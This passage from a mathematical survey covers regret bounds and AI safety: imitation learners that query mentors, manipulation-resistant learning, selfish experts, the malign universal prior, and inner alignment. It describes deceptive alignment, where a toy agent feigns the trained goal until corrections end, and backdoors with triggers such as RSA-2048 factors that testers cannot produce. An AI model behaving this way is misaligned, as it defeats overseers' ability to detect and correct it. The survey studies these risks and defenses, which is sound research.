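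This learner can outperform its advisor, while the learners of Plaut and colleagues are only guaranteed to do about as well as their mentor. Over an effective horizon of $H$ rounds, Kosoy's bounds grow like $H^{3/4}$ for regret and $H^{1/4}$ for the number of delegations, powers that are about 32,000 and 32 for a million rounds. But the bounds also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, five actions and an advisor who picks the best action one time in ten, the worst-case regret bound is trivial until $H$ reaches about 70 trillion, even ignoring the unspecified constant. The environment must also have finitely many states.

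Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, allow environments that never reset and may depend on the entire past. Their learner doesn't pursue rewards and only imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert. It starts with a finite or countably infinite list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability. In each round, it does the following:

1. Update the probabilities using the demonstrator's past choices.
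2. Keep each model whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all likelier ones.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one top model of a driver gives braking a probability of 0.7 and steering 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The learner brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

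Now suppose that one of the top models is hostile. It has predicted the demonstrator perfectly so far, but gives a disastrous action a probability of 1, while the true model gives that action a probability of 0. Every action then has a probability of 0 under at least one top model, so the learner asks the demonstrator, and the answer eliminates the hostile model. As long as the true model is among the top ones, a hostile model can make the learner ask questions but can't make it do anything the demonstrator would never do.

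If the true model's prior probability is $w$, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the learner asks in round $t$, and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Since the sum is finite, questions must eventually become rare, but this can take a very long time. With two actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the true model survives with probability at least 99 percent, but the right side is about $4.8\times10^{19}$. At a billion rounds per second, the learner could ask in every round for about 1,500 years without violating the bound.

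The learner did much better in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It had 531,441 models of the agent and asked roughly 487 times in 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which involved an actual request. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The simulation satisfied the theorem's main assumption because the true model was among the learner's models.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any bad event the demonstrator would rarely cause. If the true model is among the top ones, asking with probability $\theta$ makes any action at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. Twenty rounds with $\theta = 0.1$ multiply the chance of a bad event by at most about 6.7. The general theorem is far weaker because it has to allow for so many questions. For 1,000 rounds and the same $w$ and $\alpha$, its bound falls below 1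 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has about 158 million zeros after the decimal point. The theorem is most useful for events the demonstrator would never cause, because the bound is then zero.

### Does this solve inner alignment?

The inner alignment problem is how to make a system's learned objective match the one its designers trained it on. Cohen and colleagues announced their paper in a forum post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. They wrote that their construction limits what "mesa-optimizers" (learned models with their own objectives) could accomplish, but that eliminating them in practice might not be easy.

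Some commenters thought the title claimed too much for a result about imitation. One pointed out that Christiano's approach to alignment involves many successive rounds of imitation, and small errors could accumulate across rounds even if each one has a guarantee.

Christiano's own objection concerned the prior. Suppose all models are deterministic, the true one has prior weight $\delta$, and the hostile ones have a combined weight of $\varepsilon$. If the learner ignores disagreement from groups with a combined weight below $\delta$, each question that hostile models cause eliminates at least $\delta$ of their weight, so they can cause at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ questions. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is 500,000 questions, which might be acceptable.

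Christiano accepted this kind of argument but saw a significant chance that the ratio would be $2^{100}$ or more. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, a hostile program needs to be only 100 bits (about 13 characters of text) shorter than the true model to have that advantage. A hostile program could well be shorter if it contained a simple goal and worked out how to imitate a human as a means to that goal, instead of describing the human directly.

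Christiano also expected efficient training methods to run one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing a huge number could take far too much computation. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because ordinary training produces a single set of weights, not a list of alternatives with probabilities. The theorem limits hostile models inside an idealized Bayesian learner, and nobody has shown that a practical approximation would keep the guarantee.

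### When asking for help isn't enough

All the guarantees with a mentor require the learner's class to contain the truth. If no model of the demonstrator is right, the top models may agree on the same wrong action, and the learner will take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in many settings and hope that a good approximation to the true model would be enough, but they don't prove it. Enlarging the class to include all possible policies would ensure that it contains the mentor's, but its members would disagree on every new input, so the learner would never stop asking.

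The similarity check used by Plaut and colleagues limits the harm from each mistake even if the class is wrong, but it doesn't limit the number of mistakes. In the example with $n = 1$ and a million rounds, suppose the best policy in the class differs from the mentor's in 1 percent of rounds. That means about 10,000 mistakes, each with a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 in 10,000, which is enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not.

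The mentor also has to be reliable. Regret measures only the risk the learner adds to the mentor's, so if the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, a learner with zero regret still has a 63 percent chance of causing one over a million rounds. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies a learner that buys answers from imperfect experts and learns to correct them. Its regret bound covers the prediction errors made while learning those corrections, but it assumes that a fixed linear rule gives the best correction for each expert. This approach is reasonable for ordinary prediction but harder to use when one of those early errors could be fatal.

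A reliable mentor may still be too slow. The theorems assume that the answer arrives before the learner has to act, but a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 140 meters in the five seconds its driver takes to respond. Answering the questions can also take many people. If a system makes a million decisions a day and asks about 3 percent of the time, at one minute per answer, it needs roughly 66 people working eight-hour shifts. Christiano also worried that many AI systems might stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting could be dangerous.

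Finally, Plaut and colleagues need a measure of similarity under which similar inputs carry similar risks. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a suitable measure would have to put the two spots far apart. The learner needn't know how the measure works, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from the nearest relevant example.

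Counting changed pixels would be a bad way to measure the difference between two camera images. A distant child on a road might occupy 100 pixels in an image of a million, so the pictures with and without the child would be 99.99 percent identical. A better measure would have to count the child as a large difference without doing the same for every new shadow. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

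## What if the adversary is among the experts, users or advisers?

Unlike the learners in the last section, Hedge doesn't need a mentor it can trust. Its proof assumes nothing about where advice comes from, so even if 999 of 1,000 experts are trying to make the learner fail, its regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 186. The proof does require that the learner receives true losses and that no loss exceeds 1. The learner will discover the next day that an expert lied about the weather forecast, but it may never discover that someone lied about whether it rained.

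### An expert that lies at the right moments

Even when the losses are true, the learner needs a suitable learning rate. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a learner with two experts. One is honest but occasionally wrong, while the other knows every outcome in advance and aims to maximize the learner's loss.

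Suppose the honest expert is right 90 percent of the time, the experts start with equal weight, and the learner halves an expert's weight after each error. The malicious expert lies while it has half of the total weight. When a lie reduces its share to a third, it tells the truth until a mistake by the honest expert brings the malicious expert's share back to half. In a long game, this raises the learner's average loss from 0.1, the honest expert's error rate, to 0.115. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can raise it above $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

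Halving corresponds to $\eta \approx 0.69$ in Hedge, and at that rate the regret bound allows an extra loss of about 0.087 in every round. If the learner makes its rate proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the ordinary regret bound limits the extra loss to about 118 over 10,000 rounds, whatever the malicious expert does.

### When users lie about the losses

False reports are a more serious problem. Suppose an online marketplace recommends one of two merchants. Sixty percent of users are honest, and their average loss is 0.2 with merchant A and 0.5 with merchant B. The other 40 percent work for B and always report a loss of 1 for A and 0 for B. The reported averages are then 0.52 for A and 0.30 for B, so Hedge settles on B. Its regret on the reported losses is low, but honest users lose an average of 0.3 more per decision than they would with A.

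In the 2017 thesis on manipulation, Christiano therefore measures regret only on the decisions that matter. In each round the learner makes a choice for one user $u_t$, whose identity it knows, and that user reports the losses. Let $H$ be the set of honest users, which the learner doesn't know. The regret over $H$ is

$$R_T(H) = \sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\ell_t(a_t) - \min_i\sum_{t:\,u_t\in H}\ell_t(i).$$

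The bounds hold for every set $H$ at once, so $H$ could also be a group of users with similar tastes.

A learner given the set $H$ of honest users could ignore everyone else's reports. Each expert would be "awake" when the active user was honest and "asleep" otherwise. Algorithms for sleeping experts already existed, and they do almost as well as each expert over the rounds when it is awake. Without $H$, the learner could in principle include a copy of every expert for every possible $H$, since regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of experts. But 10,000 users have $2^{10{,}000}$ subsets, which is far too many copies to run.

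Christiano instead gives each expert $i$ a small online learner of its own, which decides when that expert is awake. In round $t$ it outputs a number $z_t(i)$ between 0 (asleep) and 1 (awake), and its loss is

$$z_t(i)\,\big(\ell_t(i)-\bar\ell_t\big),$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the main learner's loss. In the simplest version, $z_t(i)$ starts near 1 for every user and falls for users whose reports make the expert look worse than the main learner. In the marketplace, the expert that recommends A soon sleeps whenever one of B's people is active, and their reports stop counting against it.

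An expert's advantage is the main learner's loss minus the expert's loss. Because the small learner has low regret, each expert's advantage while awake is almost as large as it would be if the expert were awake for exactly the users in $H$. The sleeping-experts guarantee keeps every expert's advantage while awake small, so no expert can have a large advantage on $H$.

If each user makes $k$ decisions and a fraction $\alpha$ of users are manipulators, the extra regret per user is of order $\sqrt{k\alpha}$. With 10,000 users, a quarter of them manipulators, and 100 decisions each, that is $\sqrt{25} = 5$ per user, or 0.05 per decision, ignoring constants. A user who ran Hedge alone on 1,000 experts would have a regret bound of about 18.6 over those 100 decisions. Pooling reports spreads the regret from finding the best expert across users, so each user's share of it is almost zero. With only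 one decision per user, the bound is 0.5, which gives little protection.

This version counts everyone's decisions, so manipulators could weaken the bound by sending more reports. Another version counts only the decisions of users in $H$. Ignoring constants, its bound is about 30 percent higher in this example.

A social graph can improve the bound considerably, because fake accounts are easy to create but honest people rarely befriend them. Suppose every user has $d$ friends, and let $\alpha_E$ be the share of friendships that connect a user in $H$ to one outside it. Christiano's algorithm keeps a table that estimates, for every pair of users, how likely they are to belong to the same group, and it starts from the assumption that friends usually do. Its bound replaces $\alpha$ with

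$$\alpha_E + \frac{\ln d}{d}.$$

If each user has 200 friends and one friendship in a thousand crosses the boundary, this is about 0.0275. The bound per user falls from 5 to about 1.7 for 100 decisions, and from 0.5 to 0.17 for a single decision. Most of what remains comes from the term $(\ln d)/d$. Christiano knew of no statistical reason why a better algorithm couldn't reduce it to $1/d$.

Pooling helps much less with bandit feedback and many options. Suppose there are 1,000 merchants and each user makes 500 purchases. Christiano proves that, for any algorithm, there is some group of users who would have had no loss with one particular merchant but were never sent there, and the learner's loss on that group is proportional to the number of purchases. Nobody could have identified this group in advance, but a bound that holds for every $H$ has to cover it. Awerbuch and Kleinberg had obtained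 better bounds by assuming that all honest users have the same expected loss from each option.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a related system in which users accept or reject proposed interactions. It works even if a large majority of users are malicious, and needs only a constant number of interactions per user. These results limit the damage per manipulator, but someone who can create a million accounts may still do a lot of harm. The thesis suggests charging every user an entry fee and redistributing the money, but leaves the details open.

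### Experts that want influence

Experts may also misreport their beliefs without wanting to harm the learner. For example, pollsters may do so to get a high rating from a website that combines their polls. The regret bound still holds, but it compares the learner with the experts' reports, which may be less accurate than their beliefs.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who want as much weight as possible. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. An expert who believes that the outcome will be 1 with probability $b$ has an expected loss of

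$$b(1-p)+(1-b)p = b+(1-2b)p.$$

For $b = 0.49$ this is $0.49 + 0.02p$, so the expert does best by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain of a 1 and reports 1, the learner receives two reports that average 0.5, although the experts' beliefs average about 0.75.

With squared loss, the expected loss is smallest at $p = b$, so an expert does best by reporting honestly. Losses with this property are called proper. But a designer who cares about absolute error can't simply switch to squared loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild conditions, when experts are selfish, no algorithm for absolute loss has sublinear regret measured against their true beliefs. Their best randomized algorithm may have up to 2.62 times the best expert's loss in a long game, whereas with honest experts that factor approaches 1.

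Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, since reputation is relative. Then even squared loss isn't enough to make honest reporting optimal. Suppose there are three experts, the learner multiplies each weight by $1 - 0.5\,\ell_t(i)$, and two experts report 0. The third believes the probability is 0.5 but gets the largest expected share by reporting about 0.53. If the outcome is 1, the other two lose half their weight, so extra weight raises the third expert's share more than it would if the outcome were 0.

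Their solution treats each round as a bet in which every expert stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its share $\pi_t(i)$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i)=\pi_t(i)\big(1-\eta L_t(i)\big),\qquad L_t(i)=\ell_t(i)-\sum_j\pi_t(j)\,\ell_t(j).$$

Experts that do better than the weighted average take weight from the others, and the shares always sum to 1 without rescaling. An expert's next share is a linear function of its own loss, so with a proper loss the expert can't gain by lying.

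The regret proof is short. The best expert $i^*$ starts with a share of $1/N$ and can never have more than 1. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x\le 1/2$ gives

$$0\ge -\ln N-\eta\sum_t L_t(i^*)-\eta^2\sum_t L_t(i^*)^2.$$

The regret is $-\sum_t L_t(i^*)$, so it is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T$, or $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$ with the best $\eta$. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 526, almost three times Hedge's. Freeman and colleagues also give a version for bandit feedback, with regret of order $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), no choice of this version's parameters avoids regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

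These experts only think about the next round. An expert hoping for a prize at the end of a tournament might accept a smaller share now to get a larger one later. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first algorithm with sublinear regret under which experts who plan ahead also do best by telling the truth. Before each choice, the algorithm runs a lottery for every past round. Each lottery picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss in the round. The learner then follows the expert with the fewest points. An honest report minimizes the expert's expected chance of a point in that round and doesn't affect the lotteries for other rounds.

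The proof assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent. It guarantees regret of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, which is much weaker than Hedge's guarantee. With $N = 1{,}000$ experts and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt{TN}$ alone is about 3,160. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that any truthful method must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$, but they have not proved it.

### Hypotheses that wait for an important decision

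An expert might also tell the truth for a long time to gain influence and then misuse it. Suppose Hedge has two experts and is tuned for 10,000 rounds. One expert builds up a lead of 200 in total loss, then lies in each of the next 200 rounds while the other is always right. The learner's loss over those rounds is about 170, but its regret falls because the better expert's total loss has risen by 200.

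The most extreme version of this problem concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. It is a mixture of all computer programs that output strings of bits, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The mixture is far too large to compute, but its total logarithmic loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any program by at most the program's length. If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the mixture's total loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits. Each time the mixture gives the correct outcome a probability of only one in a thousand, it adds about 10 bits to that loss, so it can make at most about 100 such errors, however long the data are.

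In a 2016 essay, Christiano argued that hostile agents inside some programs might choose when those errors happen. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later developed the argument with more examples. A very short program can simulate a large universe with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve there. Its inhabitants might realize that the universal prior contains their universe, and that someone elsewhere might use this prior to make important decisions. They could work out which parts of their universe a short program would read as output, and place accurate predictions there. Their program would gain weight, and when an important decision came along, they could change the prediction to suit their own goals.

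These programs could outweigh an honest one because they may need fewer bits to pick out the right data. An honest program that predicts a camera's recordings must describe the laws of physics and also pick out that camera from everything else in the universe. A civilization can limit itself to data that someone will use for an important decision, and its reasoning adds nothing to the program's length. Suppose picking out the camera takes an honest program 200 bits. Christiano thought the hostile programs might have a combined weight of more than one in a billion, or about $2^{-30}$. If they divided this weight evenly among $2^{100}$ important sequences, each sequence would get $2^{-130}$. The hostile programs for each sequence would still outweigh the honest program by a factor of $2^{70}$, ignoring the bits it needs to describe physics.

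Critics reply that the inhabitants can't see their program's output. The instructions that write the output are separate from those that run the universe, and for every program that writes a 1 at some point, an equally short one writes a 0 there. The inhabitants therefore can't know which of their actions affect the output, or how. Christiano's essay proposed that they could send messages through many simple channels at once. The critics answer that a program with a lot of weight probably outputs something complicated about its universe, which would be hard to control. The inhabitants might also believe that their simulation will end after a wrong prediction, which would give most of them a strong reason not to make one.

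These replies reduce the weight of hostile programs, but nobody has shown that they reduce it by more than the factor of about $2^{70}$ that the original argument suggests. That factor is also unproven and depends on guesses about civilizations in other universes. Like Cohen and colleagues' theorem on imitation, the argument doesn't apply directly to neural networks.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* accepts that the universal prior is malign and looks for remedies. In its example, people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If they act on the prediction immediately, they won't learn of an error until a year later, so a guarantee of at most 100 errors doesn't protect them.

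### Advisers that compete

Advice from AI systems raises a similar problem if each system has its own goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that a user may still do well if the advisers' goals differ in the right way. The user chooses an action $a$, and its value also depends on an unknown state of the world $y$. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility and $U_i(a,y)$ that of adviser $i$. The condition is that some average of the advisers' utilities is close to the user's. Formally, there must be nonnegative weights $w_i$ that sum to 1 and a constant $c$ such that, for all $a$ and $y$,

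$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

In one of their examples, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each of which values the patient's recovery but also gives extra value to its own sponsor's drugs. Suppose three systems each add 0.3 to the value of their own sponsor's drugs. If every drug comes from one of the three sponsors, the average adds 0.1 to every drug. A constant can cancel that, so $\varepsilon = 0$. But if the best treatment is exercise, which no sponsor sells, the average adds 0.1 to every drug and nothing to exercise. The best constant then leaves $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

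Each provider commits to a rule for how its system will talk to the user, who knows these rules and responds optimally. Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, where no provider can gain by changing its rule alone. Let $V^*$ be the utility the user could get from one perfectly aligned adviser. In the simplest case, where such an adviser could always lead the user to the best action given everyone's information, the user's utility in any equilibrium is at least $V^* - 2\varepsilon$, or $V^* - 0.1$ in the exercise example.

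To see why, suppose one provider switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user then gets at least $V^*$, and the outcome is the same whichever provider switches. In equilibrium no provider would gain by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either. That average differs from the user's utility by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from the constant, so the user's equilibrium utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below $V^*$.

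In another version, the user tests every adviser and then relies only on the best one. This version assumes nothing about what an aligned adviser could communicate, but the user has to know each adviser's average value over all cases, including rare ones. Neither result covers providers that make binding agreements with each other.

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues used a language model with a handwritten prompt as the "human" and 100 rephrasings of that prompt as imperfectly aligned AIs, and had them all judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. They ran similar tests on average human movie ratings and on survey answers from real people and language models. In all three tests, the best weighted average of the AIs matched the human answers substantially better than any single AI. The best weighted average can't do worse than the best single AI, since it can give that AI all the weight,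 so only the size of the improvement is informative. They also computed equilibria for a simple version of the game in which the user picks one adviser. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and sometimes much better.

Averaging mainly removes errors that differ between advisers. If 100 advisers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.02. If they all overrate the same action by 0.1, every weighted average of their ratings also overrates it by 0.1. Companies that train on similar data may well produce advisers that share errors.

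### Debate as a repeated game

The debates in Buhl and colleagues' safety case are also contests between advisers. Each possible argument is an action, so even 100-word arguments, with 10,000 choices for each word, give $10^{400}$ actions. Hedge's regret bound after 10,000 rounds would be about 2,150, or 0.21 per round, but no computer could store a weight for each action.

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the learner an oracle, a procedure that searches for good actions, as an AI model might search for good arguments. They work out when this makes low regret computationally feasible. Their algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. It also controls internal regret, which measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Ideas from this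 analysis helped in their experiments with AI debate.

In a game where one debater's gain is the other's loss, low regret brings the debaters' average strategies close to an equilibrium. If each has an average regret of 0.02, neither could gain more than 0.04 per round by switching strategies against the other's average play. Supporters of debate hope that honesty wins in equilibrium because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But if the judge believes a certain false claim even after hearing the best refutation, the debater who defends it wins every time and neither debater has any regret.

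## Which results take the worst case over the learned function itself?

Hedge can tolerate dishonest experts because its designer wrote the rule that weighs their advice. The designer of a neural network writes only a training procedure, and can't be sure what the resulting function will do on new inputs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and named the inner alignment problem. They consider networks that search internally for outputs that score well on some objective. Training selects a network for its outputs on the training data, so it can select one with any objective that leads to the right outputs there.

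In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red objects behave identically during training. If later mazes contain blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent that seeks red objects will still navigate well, but it will go to those objects instead of the doors.

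More informative data don't always help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives with the light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light. But an agent that only wants to press the button acts just like one that wants the light, so both earn the same rewards, and training can't favor either one on the basis of reward.

Hubinger and colleagues expected most objectives that do well in training to be wrong, because many objectives fit the training data and only one is intended. The number of wrong objectives doesn't give the probability of learning one, since training doesn't pick objectives at random. They also argued that wrong objectives may be easier to learn. For example, humans evolved to dislike pain rather than to want to spread their genes. A child who wanted only to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe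 slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger and colleagues supported their case with arguments like these rather than experiments.

### Watching a learner doesn't reveal its objective

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about learners with low regret in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The paper is about an AI system, such as a movie recommender, that infers what people want while they are still finding out themselves, but the same mathematics applies to developers who watch an AI system. An observer sees a learner's actions but not its rewards, and has to estimate the reward function. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, a sublinear function.

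The observer can easily find good actions by copying the learner one round late. It does this if it always guesses that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0, and then acts on that guess. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's regret is at most $1 + f(T)$, where $f(T)$ is the learner's regret bound. If the learner's bound is 186, the observer's is 187.

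An observer may never learn the rest of the reward function, because a learner that always picks action $a_1$ has zero regret under every reward function that ranks $a_1$ first or tied for first. With two actions, the rewards could be $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$, and for at least one of these the observer's average error per round is at least 0.35, however long it watches. With three actions, the rewards could be $(1, 0.9, 0)$ or $(1, 0, 0.9)$. If $a_1$ is unavailable, the best action is $a_2$ under the first and $a_3$ under the second.

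Under a stronger assumption, the learner's suboptimal choices also provide information about the rewards. Suppose it picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, where $R(a)$ is its current estimate of the action's reward, and these estimates approach the true rewards. With $\beta = 1$, an action that it eventually picks twice as often as another has a reward about 0.69 higher. But this inference assumes a fixed link between choices and goals, which would not hold for a system that behaved well only to avoid correction.

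### What would a guarantee have to cover?

If designers can't identify the learned objective, a guarantee has to hold for every function that training might have produced, given what they observed. Without restrictions, such a guarantee is vacuous, as the three-sensor valve example showed. Any useful result must limit the functions, the inputs on which they can do harm, or how an opponent may choose among the functions. Fixing a comparison class in online learning is a similar restriction.

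The simplest restriction is that deployment looks exactly like training. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that builds on the 2019 paper, considers a model with a fixed but unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at each step. If all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand and the model behaves acceptably for $n$ training steps, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in $m$ deployment steps is

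$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million clean training steps, this is about 1 percent for 10,000 deployment steps, but 50 percent for a million.

Even this guarantee can fail if a model can distinguish training from deployment. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a toy agent whose objective is to reach corner B of a grid, while training rewards corner A. The agent acts five times, and training can correct it only after its first and second actions. If it goes to B first, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. It can reach B three times by going to A until the corrections end. This behavior, which they call deceptive alignment, requires an objective that extends beyond the next training update, some information about what training rewards, and an expectation that correction will end.

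Testers may be unable to produce the input that would expose such a model. The essay's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody had published. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those factors can check them with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to build the input. The essay therefore suggests that the tester describe the input instead of building it. Someone must then predict what the model would do on that input, which probably means inspecting the model's internals.

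### Training on the situations of greatest regret

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested choosing training environments adversarially, so that every wrong objective that is easier to learn than the right one fails in at least one of them. They warned that this gets exponentially harder as the right objective gets more complex. If we measure how hard an objective is to learn by its length in bits, a 50-bit objective has about $10^{15}$ easier alternatives. But one environment can rule out many alternatives at once. If each environment eliminated half of those remaining, about 50 environments would be enough, as in the halving algorithm.

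*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this idea and proves theorems about it. In its main example, a mouse should find cheese in a maze, but in nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for the intended goal.

Each maze is a level $\theta$, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regret of the policy in the level is

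$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Unlike in online learning, the benchmark here is the best policy for each level separately, not the best single strategy overall.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

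Ordinary training seeks a policy whose average return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average return in deployment. In training, this policy loses nothing in levels where the goals can't be told apart and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. For example, if one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.001 on average. If 90 percent of deployment mazes are distinguishing with $C = 0.8$, the same mouse loses more than 0.72 on average in deployment.

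Minimax regret training looks for a policy whose regret is small even in the levels that are worst for it. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal everywhere and has zero regret. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal means that

$$\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}[G(\pi;\theta)] \le \varepsilon$$

for every distribution $\Lambda$ over the same levels. This covers every policy that meets the condition, whatever goal it pursues.

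The proof is nearly immediate, because the condition already requires low regret everywhere. The converse also holds, so only such policies are safe against all changes in the distribution. The difficulty is therefore in training, since getting within 0.001 of the best return is much harder in the worst maze than on average. Choosing training mazes by their regret should help. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary fills the training set with those mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

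An adversary that minimized the mouse's return would choose mazes where walls block the cheese. Every policy scores 0 there, so the mouse would learn nothing. In the experiments, training against this kind of adversary produced no capable policies.

Hidden information weakens the guarantee. Suppose two levels look the same, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. No policy can keep its regret below 0.5 in both levels. A policy that also has regret of 0.5 in every ordinary maze still has the smallest possible worst-case regret, so it still satisfies the theorem.

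### How well did it work?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated environments on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The first was the maze with cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Most training levels there had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to hoard keys would waste time. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from zero to 10 percent, with a baseline of 100 percent.

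To succeed, ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing in the corner and chest environments, and about 1 percent in the dish environment. Training that favored high-regret levels succeeded at 1 percent in the corner environment with every method tested. The best combination was ACCEL, which edits stored levels to make similar ones, and exact regrets from an algorithm that solves each maze. It was robust in all three environments even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

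Exact regrets are rarely available outside such simple environments. A more realistic estimate treats the highest return so far in a level as the best possible. In the chest environment, this estimate was misleading because the mouse rarely got a high return by chance in distinguishing levels. As a result, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. With no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. Some trained policies also failed at particular cheese positions.

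The method thus assumes that trainers can create situations where the goals lead to different behavior, and can reward the right behavior there. The first assumption fails if the model changes its behavior only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, since trainers can't produce them. The second fails if the judge believes false claims.

### When an opponent picks the function

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let an attacker choose the function itself. The attacker plants a backdoor, which changes the function's output on a particular input called the trigger and on almost no others. The game has four steps:

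1. The attacker picks a distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$, with outputs 0 and 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker picks a function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that differs from $f$ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

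The defender can inspect the function it receives and run it on random inputs, but never sees both functions.

With the 256 functions of three sensors, the defender can do no better than guess. The attacker makes all eight readings equally likely, picks $f$ at random and flips its output on the trigger. The result is also a random function, so nothing about it looks suspicious. With thresholds on an interval, the attacker can rarely make an allowed change, because changing the output at $x^*$ means moving the cutoff past it, which changes every output in between. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attacker can do this only for triggers very close to the cutoff, which come up at most 0.2 percent of the time.

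The VC dimension measures this difference. It is 8 for the sensor functions, which can label all eight readings in every possible way, and 1 for thresholds. For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender wins with probability

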